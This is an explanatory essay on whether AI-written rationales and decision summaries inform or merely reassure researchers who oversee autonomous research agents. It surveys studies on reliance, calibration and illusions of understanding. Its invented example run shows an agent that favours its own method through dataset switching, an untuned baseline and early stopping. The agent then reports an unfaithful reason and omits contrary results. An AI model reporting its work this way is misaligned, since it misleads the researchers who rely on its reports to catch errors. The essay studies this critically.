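# AI-written rationales and decision summaries as a way of keeping researchers informed

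## What AI-written rationales are and what they are meant to do

In an AI-written rationale, an AI system gives its reasons for a choice it made. A decision summary is the system's short account of the choices that went into a whole piece of work, usually with reasons and results. Both have become common because AI systems now carry out long research tasks largely on their own, writing the code, running the experiments and interpreting the output. A researcher who hands over such a task often learns what happened from a page the system wrote about its own work.

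She needs that page to decide whether to accept the result, catch mistakes, choose the next experiment, and answer for the work when a colleague or reviewer asks about it. A page can read well and help with none of these, so it is an open question whether such texts leave researchers better informed or only more confident.

### An invented research run

This run is invented, but each choice in it is ordinary. A researcher wants to know whether a text classifier (a program that sorts texts into categories, here positive, negative and mixed reviews) becomes more accurate if its training gives extra weight to the examples it gets wrong. She gives the question to an agent (an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks using tools such as a code runner) and goes home.

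The agent first writes a plan to find a public dataset, train the classifier with and without the extra weighting, repeat each training five times from different random starting points, and compare the results. It downloads a collection of film reviews and one of product reviews. In a quick trial on the film reviews, the new method does 0.4 percentage points worse than the old one. The agent then switches to the product reviews and uses them from then on.

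The agent compares the new method with a baseline, the ordinary classifier at its default settings. For the new method, it tries twelve settings and keeps the best. It then measures accuracy, which is the share of reviews sorted correctly, and a balanced score that counts the rare "mixed" category as much as the common ones. The new method has higher accuracy than the baseline but a lower balanced score. After three of the five repeats, the average gain in accuracy is 1.2 points, and the agent stops with computing budget left.

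Then it writes one page with the question, a sentence explaining that the product reviews make a good test because their labels are clean, a chart, some ideas for further work, and the finding that accuracy rose from 90.1% to 91.3% over three repeats. The page omits the film reviews, the twelve settings and the balanced score.

All five choices (dataset, baseline, metric, stopping point and results to report) were judgment calls, meaning that each had more than one defensible option. A careful human colleague might have made any one of them. But all five favor the new method, and the researcher who reads the page the next morning is unlikely to notice that.

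### What the human sees and what stays in the log

The run leaves several records, and it matters who wrote each one. The log is a record of the agent's actions kept by the surrounding software, not written by the agent. In this example it has 212 entries, including those for the film-review trial and all twelve settings. A self-report is any text in which an agent describes its own work, including its closing message to the user. The researcher's page is both a self-report and a decision summary, and the sentence about clean labels is a rationale.

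Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) point out in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* that older research on trust in automation assumed a designer had chosen what the operator sees, such as a confidence display. An agent, however, writes the account of its own work. The paper's study of real coding sessions is based on this difference. The agent writes its plan and its report, and a reader can check both against a log that the agent did not write.

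Users may also see a trace, a display of the agent's steps, reasons and intermediate results. A trace can reproduce the whole log or only a tidied selection from it. The chain of thought is the reasoning text that a model writes before it answers. Often little of it is available, although it is the natural place to look for why the agent dropped the film reviews. Only 11.5% of the sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied contained any such text. Its median length was 40 characters, which suggests that it was a summary of the reasoning rather than the reasoning itself.

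Most real sessions involve less activity per instruction than the invented run. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Each user instruction set off about ten actions on average, and sometimes over 100. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take and what counts as done, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which code to write and which commands to run. These shares come from a model that read the transcripts, and they leave out non-interactive use, which is a substantial part of total use.

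This division of labour is riskier in research than in ordinary software, where the person decides what to build and a failing test will expose at least some of the bad execution. In the invented run, leaving the baseline at its default settings looks like a detail of execution, but it may account for the entire finding.

### Plausible, faithful, accurate, complete

A rationale or summary may have or lack each of four properties. The example sentences below could all have come from the invented run.

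| Property | What it requires | A sentence that fails | Why it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Readers find the text convincing | "I used the product reviews because their folder came first in the alphabet." | This could be the real reason, but few researchers would accept it as a good one |
| Faithful | The text names the factors that in fact determined the choice | "I used the product reviews because their labels are clean." | The labels are clean, but the agent switched because of the poor result on the film reviews |
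| Accurate | Statements about actions and results match the log and the files | "I repeated each training five times." | The log contains three repeats |
| Complete | The text includes whatever would change a reader's judgment | "Accuracy rose from 90.1% to 91.3%." | Every word is true, but the film reviews and the balanced score are missing |

Accuracy is the easiest of these to check, since anyone with the log can count the repeats. Faithfulness is much harder. The log shows that the agent switched to the product reviews right after the bad result on the film reviews, which makes the sentence about clean labels suspicious, but the agent might have switched even after a good result. Finding out would require rerunning the agent with a good result on the film reviews to see whether it still switches. Tests of faithfulness often change one factor in this way.

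A summary can be more or less complete, but one that covered all 212 actions would be another log that nobody would want to read. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that a closing report referred to about one action in eleven. That need not be a problem, since many actions amount to opening a file. It matters more whether the report includes the judgment calls, and a report could mention half of all actions and still leave out the film reviews.

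Plausibility differs from the rest in one respect: a reader can judge it from the page alone.

### What it would mean to be informed

Many of the terms used to describe readers concern reliance. Overreliance means accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong. Appropriate reliance means accepting the output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. A general rise in acceptance is easy to mistake for better judgment.

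Suppose a researcher reviews 100 runs, of which 80 are sound and 20 are flawed. Without summaries, she accepts 60 of the sound runs and 10 of the flawed ones, so she decides correctly 70 times. With summaries, she accepts 76 sound runs and 16 flawed ones, so she decides correctly 80 times. This improvement doesn't show that she is better informed, because accepting all 100 runs unread would also be correct 80 times. She also now accepts 80% of the flawed runs, up from 50%. If the next batch has 40 sound runs and 60 flawed ones, the same acceptance rates give her 60 correct decisions without summaries and only 50 with them. The overall score therefore depends on how often the agent is wrong, and it can rise even when the researcher catches fewer errors.

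Calibration is the match between how confident people are and how often they are right. A researcher who is 90% sure of each of ten findings is well calibrated if about nine hold up, and overconfident if only six do. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich start from a theory of trust in automation in which calibration depends on whether the operator has accurate information about the system's performance, process and purpose. An agent's self-report is supposed to supply some of that information.

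"Informed" is a looser word, but there are practical ways to test for it. One is to see whether the reader can find an error, such as the agent tuning only one of the two classifiers. Another is to have her predict the agent's next choice, for instance whether it would again abandon a dataset after a bad early result. One could also ask her to explain to a colleague from memory why the comparison used product reviews, or to list the options the agent considered and rejected.

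These tests can give different answers for the same reader. The researcher could do well at explaining by repeating the line about clean labels, but her explanation would be wrong. Prediction is better at exposing an unfaithful rationale, because if she believes that line, she will expect the agent to keep any dataset with clean labels, and eventually it will reject one. Finding errors is probably closest to what she needs in practice. It is also a demanding test of a summary, since nothing on her page points to the twelve settings. Knowing the rejected options would help, because a reader who learns that a second dataset existed can at least ask what happened to it.

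### How much research AI now leads

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude models had led 26% of its AI research and development in August and collaborated on more than 90% (Soni 2026, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, Reuters). None of the work it measured was fully autonomous. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes measures of how much AI research and development AI itself performs, how well people oversee the agents, and where the computing power goes.

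The term "leads" comes from *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), in which the research group Epoch AI lists over sixty tasks that make up AI research and rates the automation of each from 0 to 5. At level 3, "collaborates", the AI does large chunks of the task under close direction, and the human still makes the judgment calls. At level 4, "leads", the AI completes most of the task from a high-level request, while the human supervises, corrects the course and approves the outputs. When a task moves from level 3 to level 4, the researcher goes from making the judgment calls to approving them, and she can only approve the ones she knows about.

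AI models produced the 26% estimate. According to the Chinese technology news site IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July. Claude investigated how much AI contributed to the tasks, and a separate Claude grader assigned the levels. The figure therefore depends on an AI system's account of AI work. Epoch AI also calls its own ratings on the scale quite subjective. The trend is harder to dismiss than the exact level, because IT之家 reported that the share was under 1% in February by the same measure.

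Outside evidence supports this. The evaluation group METR had a high level of access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's central estimate that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own research work probably accounts for most of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot evaluate it themselves.

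People at OpenAI still set the research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). But the company reports that it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its researchers often run several agent sessions at once. To decide which results to pursue, they then have to judge the output of several sessions, each of which may represent days of work they did not do themselves.

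Human judgment may not stay ahead of AI judgment in choosing research steps, either. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal experiment on difficult points in real research sessions, where someone had to pick the next step. Claude matched the human's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. As that rate rises, the case for letting the agent choose gets stronger, and fewer people will have worked through the choice themselves before reading the agent's reasons for it.

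Researchers cannot realistically read the logs instead at this scale. Soni reported that about 30,000 agents were at work on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. According to IT之家, the company's monitoring system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and about 50 of these go to human reviewers. The system is meant to oversee what agents do on the company's computers, so it would presumably not flag an untuned baseline. A second AI system could read the logs for research quality, but the researcher would then depend on that system's summary.

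*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Participants thought heavily automated research would probably produce fewer outputs that humans can read, and leave less time to review them, partly because competition pushes the leading companies to move fast.

### Two links that must both hold

A decision summary informs its readers only if it gives the AI's real reasons, accurately describes what the AI did, and includes the judgment calls that matter. Readers must also read it, understand it, and decide differently when its content calls for that.

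A weakness in either link limits what the other can achieve. Let *p* be the chance that a flaw in the work appears in the summary, and *q* the chance that the reader notices a flaw that appears there. She then catches the flaw through the summary with probability *p* × *q*. If both are 0.5, she catches one flaw in four, and perfecting only one link raises that to one in two. In the invented run, *p* was zero for the untuned baseline, so reading the summary more carefully would not have helped. If the agent had added a sentence near the bottom of the page saying that it tuned only the new method, the outcome would have depended on whether the researcher read that far and saw why it mattered.

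## Arguments for expecting explanations to inform, or only to reassure

Adding reasons to a summary takes an agent almost no extra work, so a research group loses little by asking for them unless they mislead. People who study explanations disagree about how likely that is.

### The case for rationales

A rationale can expose an assumption while there is still time to object. Suppose the agent in the invented run had written, before training anything, that it would leave the ordinary classifier at its default settings because those usually work well. A researcher who has tuned classifiers herself would doubt this and could reply "tune both" in a few seconds. If she instead read the log the next day, she would have to notice that one classifier's settings changed twelve times and the other's never did, and then start a second run.

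Even a false reason gives people something to challenge later. Suppose a colleague asks six months later why the comparison used product reviews rather than film reviews. If the page falsely gives clean labels as the reason, the colleague can inspect the film reviews' labels. If those are just as clean, the explanation fails and someone will ask what else led to the choice.

Rationales may be more useful read together than one at a time. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, doubt that most explanations improve individual decisions, but list other uses, such as debugging a model, auditing it for a regulator and learning from a model that outperforms people. A lab that read a hundred rationales from the same agent might discover that the agent never tunes baselines, which would be hard to see from any one of them.

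A researcher also doesn't need to understand every step of a piece of work before relying on it. Keil (2010), in *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, notes that scientists' own understanding may be coarse and full of gaps, much like a layperson's, and that science works anyway. Heck (2026), in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, argues that scientists can expose such gaps if they treat every explanation as provisional and use tools like preregistration, which means recording hypotheses and analyses before seeing the data. A rationale that an AI agent writes before a run could also help expose gaps, because the agent's later actions might contradict it. If the agent writes the rationale afterwards, it already has the results and can produce reasons that fit them.

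### Explanations that make an answer easier to check

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it helps the person verify the answer. Their main example is a maze task, taken from an experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues on the effort of checking. An AI system answers whether there is a way through the maze. Without an explanation, the person must either solve the maze or trust the system's answer. If the system draws its path, she can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. Many problems in computer science are similar, in that a solution may take exponentially long to find but is quick to check. The check can only confirm that there is a way through, since a path that crosses a wall does not prove that there is none.

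Most explanations do not allow such a check. A program might label a film review "positive" and highlight the admiring phrases that influenced it most, even though the review ends by calling the film terrible. Fok and Weld call this case "plausible but wrong". A system can also give a correct answer for the wrong reason, which may lead the reader to reject the answer. Even if she doesn't, she still has to solve the problem herself.

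To support the theory, Fok and Weld tabulated 29 results from earlier studies and asked whether the person and the AI together did better than either alone. In 21 cases, the explanation did not help the person verify the AI's answer, and the team did not beat its better member. In five, the explanation did allow verification and the team did better. In the other three, the team did better without a verifiable explanation, but it also did better when people saw only the AI's answer and confidence score. The results fit the theory very closely, partly because Fok and Weld themselves judged which explanations were verifiable, in studies whose results were already public. Most of the 21 failures involved highlighted words or lists of influential factors. Only seven of the 29 results concern rationales, and four of those are among the five successes.

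A variant of the maze is closer to a research choice. The system must say which of three exits is nearest, and it draws the path to the one it picked. Fok and Weld conjecture that drawing only this path would not help, because the reader still knows nothing about the other two exits, but that drawing all three would. Similarly, the researcher can confirm the agent's statement that the product reviews have clean labels without learning whether the film reviews would have made a better test.

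Fok and Weld also claim that, for a single decision, it matters less whether an explanation is faithful than whether it is verifiable. In their view, an invented justification is good enough if it proves the answer right. That is convincing for mazes, but in research the real reason for a choice can determine whether it was sound. An agent can reasonably test its method on product reviews if it picks that dataset before seeing any results. If it picks product reviews because its method lost on film reviews, the comparison is biased, and inspecting the product reviews won't reveal this. The researcher has to be able to check the history of the choice as well as the choice itself.

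### Feeling informed

People often believe they understand how something works until they have to explain it. Rozenblit and Keil (2002) called this the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure, in which participants rated on a seven-point scale how well they understood how 48 items worked, such as zippers and can openers. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell after they wrote the explanations. People overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta.

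A researcher who has just read a summary is in a similar position to those participants before they started writing, because nobody has asked her to produce the explanation herself. The comparison is imperfect, since the participants were rating what they already knew about household objects. But *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* suggests that learners are especially likely to overestimate their understanding when someone explains things to them. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009) argues that the illusion may affect scientists too.

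One possible cause is that people confuse knowing what a device does with knowing how its parts produce that behavior, as *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests. The researcher reads on her page that extra weighting raised accuracy by 1.2 points. She can easily mistake knowing this for knowing why accuracy rose, and the reason may have more to do with the untuned baseline.

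Kling's *The Illusion of Explanatory Depth* quotes work by Fernbach, Rogers, Fox and Sloman on political policies. People felt they understood a policy less well after explaining in detail how it would work, but not after listing their reasons for supporting it. A rationale consists largely of reasons for a preference, so a reader might be able to repeat all of it without discovering what she doesn't know.

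Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, apply these ideas to science. They cite experiments showing that people mistake other people's understanding for their own. Participants who learned that scientists understood a phenomenon well reported, without any basis, that they understood it better themselves. Searching the internet and getting AI assistance on tests similarly led people to overestimate their own knowledge. A researcher could likewise mistake an agent's understanding of a project for her own, particularly when her name is on it.

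Messeri and Crockett also warn of an "illusion of exploratory breadth", in which scientists believe they are considering every testable hypothesis but consider only those that suit AI tools. The researcher's page could have this effect if she chooses her next experiment from its list of ideas for further work. Messeri and Crockett argue for this risk but did not test it on scientists, and the tools they cover mostly summarize literature, simulate or analyze data, or review papers. They think the risk may be low when people use AI for work they could do themselves, such as code they could write given enough time.

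A correct result can make a bad explanation look good. Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil (2026) recount in *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* that in the 1690s someone asked Isaac Newton which of three dice outcomes was most probable. Newton calculated the right answer, but his verbal explanation was wrong and would have led to wrong answers on slightly different problems. Someone who checked only the answer would have had no reason to doubt the explanation.

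### Overseers who stop checking

Careful readers may become less careful over time. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that overseeing agents wears down the abilities that oversight requires. They build on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that the more an automated system does, the more its operators lose the skill and awareness they need when it fails. People who approve one agent request after another stop paying attention to what they approve. Even experienced developers sometimes assume that an agent will follow its plan.

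Mitchell and colleagues also worry about how these approvals affect later models. Developers commonly train models on human feedback and judge deployed agents partly by how users respond. A tired overseer may approve a plan because its rationale reads smoothly. If the developer counts that approval as a success, training will favor confident summaries and oversimplified plans that are easy to skim, even if nobody intends it, and the next problem will be harder to notice. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a potential feedback loop and do not demonstrate it in a deployed system. They suggest checking for it by tracking whether an agent's writing becomes more confident or easier to skim as its reviewers tire.

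Mitchell and colleagues argue that better explanations and richer logs would only partly solve the problem, because explanations rely on the same attention and judgment that long use of agents erodes. They also want organizations to rotate reviewers and to have people record their own view before seeing the agent's, a form of what psychologists call cognitive forcing. Much of their evidence comes from chatbots, older automation and developers' accounts of their own experience, so it is hard to say how quickly this erosion would affect a researcher who reads summaries.

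### When the machine writes its own display

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) argues that trust should have resolution as well as calibration, meaning that differences in a system's capability should produce corresponding differences in trust. If an agent is right 70% of the time and a researcher is 70% confident in every choice it makes, she is well calibrated overall but cannot tell which choices to reject.

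Lee and See argue that appropriate trust depends on information about a system's performance (what it does and how reliably), process (how it operates) and purpose (why its designers built it). Operators can rarely observe all this directly, so they depend on a display, and superficial features of the display can change how much they trust it. For example, a formal photograph of the author made a research article seem more trustworthy, and pilots were more likely to follow an aid's advice blindly when it included detailed pictures. Lee and See first advise designers to "Design for appropriate trust not greater trust."

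When an agent writes much of the information researchers have about its work, the same mistake can affect both the work and the description. A pressure gauge can reveal that a pump controller has failed because the two usually fail separately. But an agent that wrongly judges the default settings to be good enough will probably say so in its summary.

Consistency also becomes weaker evidence. Lee and See expect trust to suffer when information about a system's purpose, process and performance does not fit together, so operators can treat a mismatch as a warning. On the researcher's page, the question, the choice of data and the 1.2-point gain fit together well, but a single agent described all three and left out the results that did not fit.

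Lee and See recommend showing operators a system's past performance and its intermediate results. This would still help with agents, as long as the information doesn't come from the agent's own account. For example, separate software could show how many of the agent's earlier findings replicated, or list every dataset in the log.

### What a convincing rationale is worth

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a rationale should change a reader's mind. Suppose that 70% of an agent's choices are sound, and that it produces a convincing rationale for 90% of the sound choices and 80% of the unsound ones. (These figures are invented.) Out of 100 choices, 63 of the 70 sound ones and 24 of the 30 unsound ones then come with a convincing rationale. The chance that a choice with a convincing rationale is sound is

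P(sound | convincing) = (0.90 × 0.70) / (0.90 × 0.70 + 0.80 × 0.30) = 0.63 / 0.87 ≈ 0.72.

So the reader's confidence should rise only from 0.70 to 0.72. If she instead assumes that the agent could write a convincing rationale for just 30% of its unsound choices, she will calculate 0.63 / (0.63 + 0.09) = 0.875, which is about 15 percentage points too high. If she accepts all 87 choices that have convincing rationales, she will expect about 11 of them to be unsound, when 24 are.

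The error grows when a piece of work contains several choices. If five independent choices each have a convincing rationale, the chance that all five are sound is about 20%, hardly better than the 17% chance without any rationales. This reader would put the chance at 51%.

She might have got the 30% from experience with human colleagues, who can find it hard to defend a bad choice. Language models seem good at defending either side. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) collected 3,000 human ratings of the plausibility of answers to commonsense questions. Model-written rationales shifted the ratings whether they argued for or against an answer, and could steer people toward less plausible answers. People have some of this ability too. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) cites evidence that people give convincing reasons even for choices whose outcomes someone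 has secretly manipulated.

How much a convincing rationale informs the reader depends on the ratio between the two rates, called the likelihood ratio. Here it is 0.90 / 0.80, or 1.125, but the reader assumes it is 3. At a ratio of 1, a convincing rationale carries no information. The feedback loop that Mitchell and colleagues describe would push the ratio toward 1, because it rewards convincing text whether or not the choice was sound.

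A rationale is diagnostic, meaning it helps separate sound choices from unsound ones, if it would be hard to produce for an unsound choice. Suppose a lab requires every rationale to list all the options the agent tried, with their results, and uses separate software to compare the list with the log. Some sound choices will now look less tidy, so perhaps only 70% will have a convincing rationale. But if the rate for unsound choices falls to 20%, a convincing rationale will raise the reader's confidence that the choice is sound from 0.70 to 0.89. The agent in the invented run could not have met this requirement without disclosing the film reviews.

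A rationale can also be diagnostic if it includes a prediction that could easily prove wrong. For example, the agent might justify using the default settings by predicting that tuning would improve the ordinary classifier by less than 0.2 points. The researcher could test this prediction without trusting the agent's account of its reasons.

### Where the two cases predict different results

Whether rationales inform readers or only reassure them, readers can be expected to like them and to accept more of the agent's work when most of it is good. Neither finding would therefore help much in deciding between the two views. The following observations would help more.

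| Observation | If rationales inform | If they only reassure |
|---|---|---|
| Readers judge flawed results | They accept fewer of them | They accept as many or more |
| Readers report their confidence | It rises mainly when they are right | It rises whether they are right or wrong |
| Experimenters change the factor that a rationale names | The agent's choice usually changes | The choice often stays the same |
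| Experimenters replace real reasons with invented ones | Readers' decisions get worse | Readers decide much as before |
| Readers predict the agent's next choice | They do better than people who saw no rationale | They do no better, but feel that they understand |
| Reviewers face planted errors over several weeks | They keep catching them | They catch fewer and approve faster |

Early results support both expectations. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, with AI help. They made the best use of correct AI answers and recovered from the most AI errors when they saw model-written explanations, but they still missed more than half of the errors. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations increased reliance on the AI without meaningfully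 improving accuracy or calibration.

The type of explanation may account for some of this disagreement. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) proposes that explanations that mainly add fluency will raise confidence more than they improve calibration, while those that show where the reader's reasoning differs from the model's will improve calibration. The task probably matters too. An LSAT question has one correct answer, and a reader can check an explanation of it against the text in front of her. When an agent justifies its choice of dataset, much of what she would need to check the justification is in the log.

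## Experiments on explanations, reliance and confidence

Most experiments on AI explanations use much simpler tasks than reviewing a research run. Participants judge whether a beer review is positive, estimate what an apartment sold for, or answer an exam question. Because the experimenters know the right answers, they can measure whether explanations help people tell good advice from bad.

### How the experiments work

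In the standard design, participants answer a question alone, see an AI system's answer, and then answer again. Some also see an explanation, and participants often rate their confidence. Many studies skip the first answer and compare separate groups instead, which is quicker but doesn't show who changed their mind.

If the answers are numbers, experimenters can calculate how far each person moved toward the advice. Let *u₁* be her first estimate, *m* the AI's estimate and *u₂* her final one. The weight of advice is

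|u₂ − u₁| / |m − u₁|.

Someone who first values an apartment at $900,000, sees a prediction of $1.3 million and settles on $1.1 million has moved halfway toward the prediction, which is a weight of advice of 0.5. Whether she should have moved that far depends on how good the prediction was.

For questions with right and wrong answers, overall accuracy can rise simply because people accept more advice from a system that is usually right, as in the example of the 100 runs. It therefore helps to measure separately how often people follow correct advice and how often they follow wrong advice. The gap between these two rates shows how well people tell correct advice from wrong advice. If explanations raise both rates by 10 percentage points, the gap stays the same.

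### More agreement, but no better judgment

By 2020, many studies had reported that people made better decisions when an AI system explained its advice. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) looked at eight of these studies and found none in which people and AI together beat the AI alone. In one, people identified fake hotel reviews with 51.1% accuracy on their own and 74.6% when the AI gave them advice with explanations. The AI alone was 87.0% accurate, so anything that made these people agree with it more often would have raised their scores.

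Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. Their 1,626 participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered LSAT questions. The AI got 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions right. Some participants saw only its answer and a confidence score. Others also saw the words or sentences that supported the answer, or, for the LSAT, a short written argument. In the review tasks, the researchers paid a bonus for scores above 90%, which nobody could reach by copying the AI.

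On the beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time alone, 89% with the AI's answer and confidence score, and 88% when they also saw an explanation. Explanations brought no significant gain on the other two tasks either. For beer reviews and LSAT questions, explaining the AI's chosen answer tended to help when the AI was right and hurt when it was wrong. On the book reviews, however, explanations raised accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people working alone got those reviews right, so people who saw the explanations may have recognized the AI's mistakes and become more cautious.

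Bansal and colleagues also tried explaining the two most likely answers whenever the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed with the AI less often on uncertain cases, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. Doubting the AI only helps people who can then work out the right answer. People still liked these explanations. On the LSAT questions, 63% of those who saw an expert-written version found the AI's help useful, compared with 45% of those who saw only a confidence score.

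Professional training may not prevent this kind of overtrust. Bansal and colleagues cite research by Kaur and colleagues in which explanations led data scientists to trust machine-learning models too much when considering whether to deploy them. That research measured self-reported trust, so it is weaker evidence of what the data scientists would decide.

### Seeing the whole formula

An explanation of a single answer leaves most of a model hidden. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested whether people do better when they can see the whole model. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with help from a simple formula. Everyone saw the same apartments and the same predictions, but only some saw the formula. It used either two or eight features and added $350,000 for each bathroom.

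In the first experiment, people who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict. But they followed its predictions for ordinary apartments no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature black box, although following them more closely would have made their own estimates more accurate. The last apartment was deliberately unusual, with one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model greatly overvalued it. People who could see the formula corrected this prediction less than people who couldn't. A second experiment with lower prices gave the same result.

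These participants could predict the model's behavior but were less likely to correct its mistake, so they were better informed by one test and worse informed by the other. Similarly, a researcher might learn from an agent's rationales that it always leaves baselines at their default settings, and so predict its next choice correctly, without realizing that this makes its comparisons unfair.

The other two experiments suggest that the formula distracted people from the apartment. In one, participants estimated all the prices before learning that there was a model. Those who then saw the formula corrected the model's mistakes better than those who saw it in the earlier experiments. In the other, a note pointed out that the apartment was unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula almost disappeared.

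Eye-tracking results are consistent with this. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) tracked where people looked while they reviewed AI advice on shift plans. When the advice came with an explanation, they spent more time looking at the explanation and less at the shift plan itself. Participants welcomed the explanations, but neither their acceptance of the advice nor their confidence changed significantly.

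Explanations can reduce overreliance when they make checking easy enough, as Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) found with the maze task that Fok and Weld used to illustrate verifiability. The apartment formula made it easy to check the model's arithmetic, but not whether a third bathroom was worth $350,000.

### Explanations from language models

More recent experiments use explanations written by language models. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, 27 master's students solved visual puzzles by inferring the missing panel in a grid of shapes. They answered first alone, then after seeing the AI's answer, and again after seeing either a model-written explanation or a heatmap of the parts of the image that influenced the AI.

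The students' accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the AI's answer, and was 48.8% after they saw the explanation. Their average confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, went from 3.66 to 3.61 and then to 3.81, so it rose after the explanation even though accuracy did not. The increase was small, however, and every student saw an explanation, so some of it may have come from looking at the puzzle a third time.

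Students who were unsure of their first answer were much more likely to adopt a conflicting answer from the AI. They did so 82% of the time when their confidence was 1, but 36% when it was 5. This may matter for a researcher reading about a run she did not watch, since she often has no answer of her own to compare with the agent's.

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, 320 participants predicted whether a student had passed a course or whether a person earned more than a certain income. They saw a table of facts, such as the student's absences and weekly study time, and a prediction from OpenAI's GPT-4o. Some also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style, which appeared word by word to encourage them to read it.

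The neutral explanations increased reliance the most, and the extremely persuasive ones seem to have put some people off. When the researchers separated correct predictions from wrong ones, they found that much of the extra reliance was on the wrong ones. They had not planned this analysis, so it needs repeating, but the result would explain why people followed a mostly correct system more often without becoming more accurate.

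In *AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), 47 trained tutors and 48 other people judged whether a tutor had praised a student effectively, with help from an AI that was right 80% of the time. When the AI was wrong, the trained tutors followed it 66% of the time if they saw only its answer and 75% if they also saw its written reasons. For the other participants, the rate rose from 76% to 80%. The reasons did not significantly improve accuracy in either group, and people took over 70% longer to decide with them. Highlighting the relevant words also slowed people down, but did not significantly increase overreliance.

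*What large language models know and what people think they know* (Steyvers et al., 2025) supports the same conclusion. According to the summary in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, people who saw a model's explanations tended to overestimate its accuracy, compared with the model's own confidence.

### Studies with better results

Explanations raised students' scores in the LSAT experiment from *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. Each of the 80 students answered ten questions, six of which the AI answered correctly. Students who saw only the AI's answers scored 48.5%, while those who also saw its explanations scored 72.5%, above the AI's own 60%. The students who saw explanations followed more of the AI's correct answers (89.2% rather than 62.5%) and corrected more of its wrong ones (47.5% rather than 27.5%).

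This is the clearest evidence here that model-written reasons can improve judgment. But each group had only 20 students, and the paper reports identical test statistics for accuracy and error correction, so at least one may be a mistake. The difference in accuracy is still large.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller benefit in a study of 240 people who judged whether the asking prices of 16 used cars were reasonable. An AI system that was right 75% of the time gave an overall assessment. Some participants also saw its separate assessments of the photographs and the specifications, and some saw written explanations. The explanations raised the share of correct decisions by 2.1 percentage points for people who saw only the overall assessment, and by 3.8 points for those who also saw the separate ones.

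People followed 74.6% of the correct advice with explanations, up from 69.9% without them. They overrode 37.7% of the wrong advice, down from 40.0%, but the decrease was not statistically significant. Mishra and colleagues therefore don't claim that explanations helped people tell correct advice from wrong advice. Most of the benefit came from people agreeing more often with a system that was better at the task than they were. Even the most accurate group was right only 66.9% of the time, so its members would have done better to accept all of the system's answers.

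The separate assessments had a clearer drawback. They led people to follow correct advice more often (74.7% of the time, up from 69.8%) but to override wrong advice less often (35.8%, down from 41.9%). If people behaved the same way with a less reliable system, the assessments would make their decisions worse if the system was right less than about 55% of the time.

This effect came from cars for which the two assessments agreed. People took agreement as a sign that the advice was correct, although the experimenters had chosen the cars so that the AI was equally accurate either way. The same model also produced both assessments, so they could share a mistake. For the same reason, a researcher should be careful when an agent reports support for its finding from two checks that it designed and interpreted itself.

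*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) gave 208 participants a choice closer to the one a researcher faces. They saw an AI system's verdicts on eight factual claims, half of them wrong, and decided each time whether to use the verdict or do more research. They could open two evidence documents on the same screen. One group saw reasons for the verdict, another saw reasons for the AI's level of certainty, and a third saw only the verdict and a certainty score.

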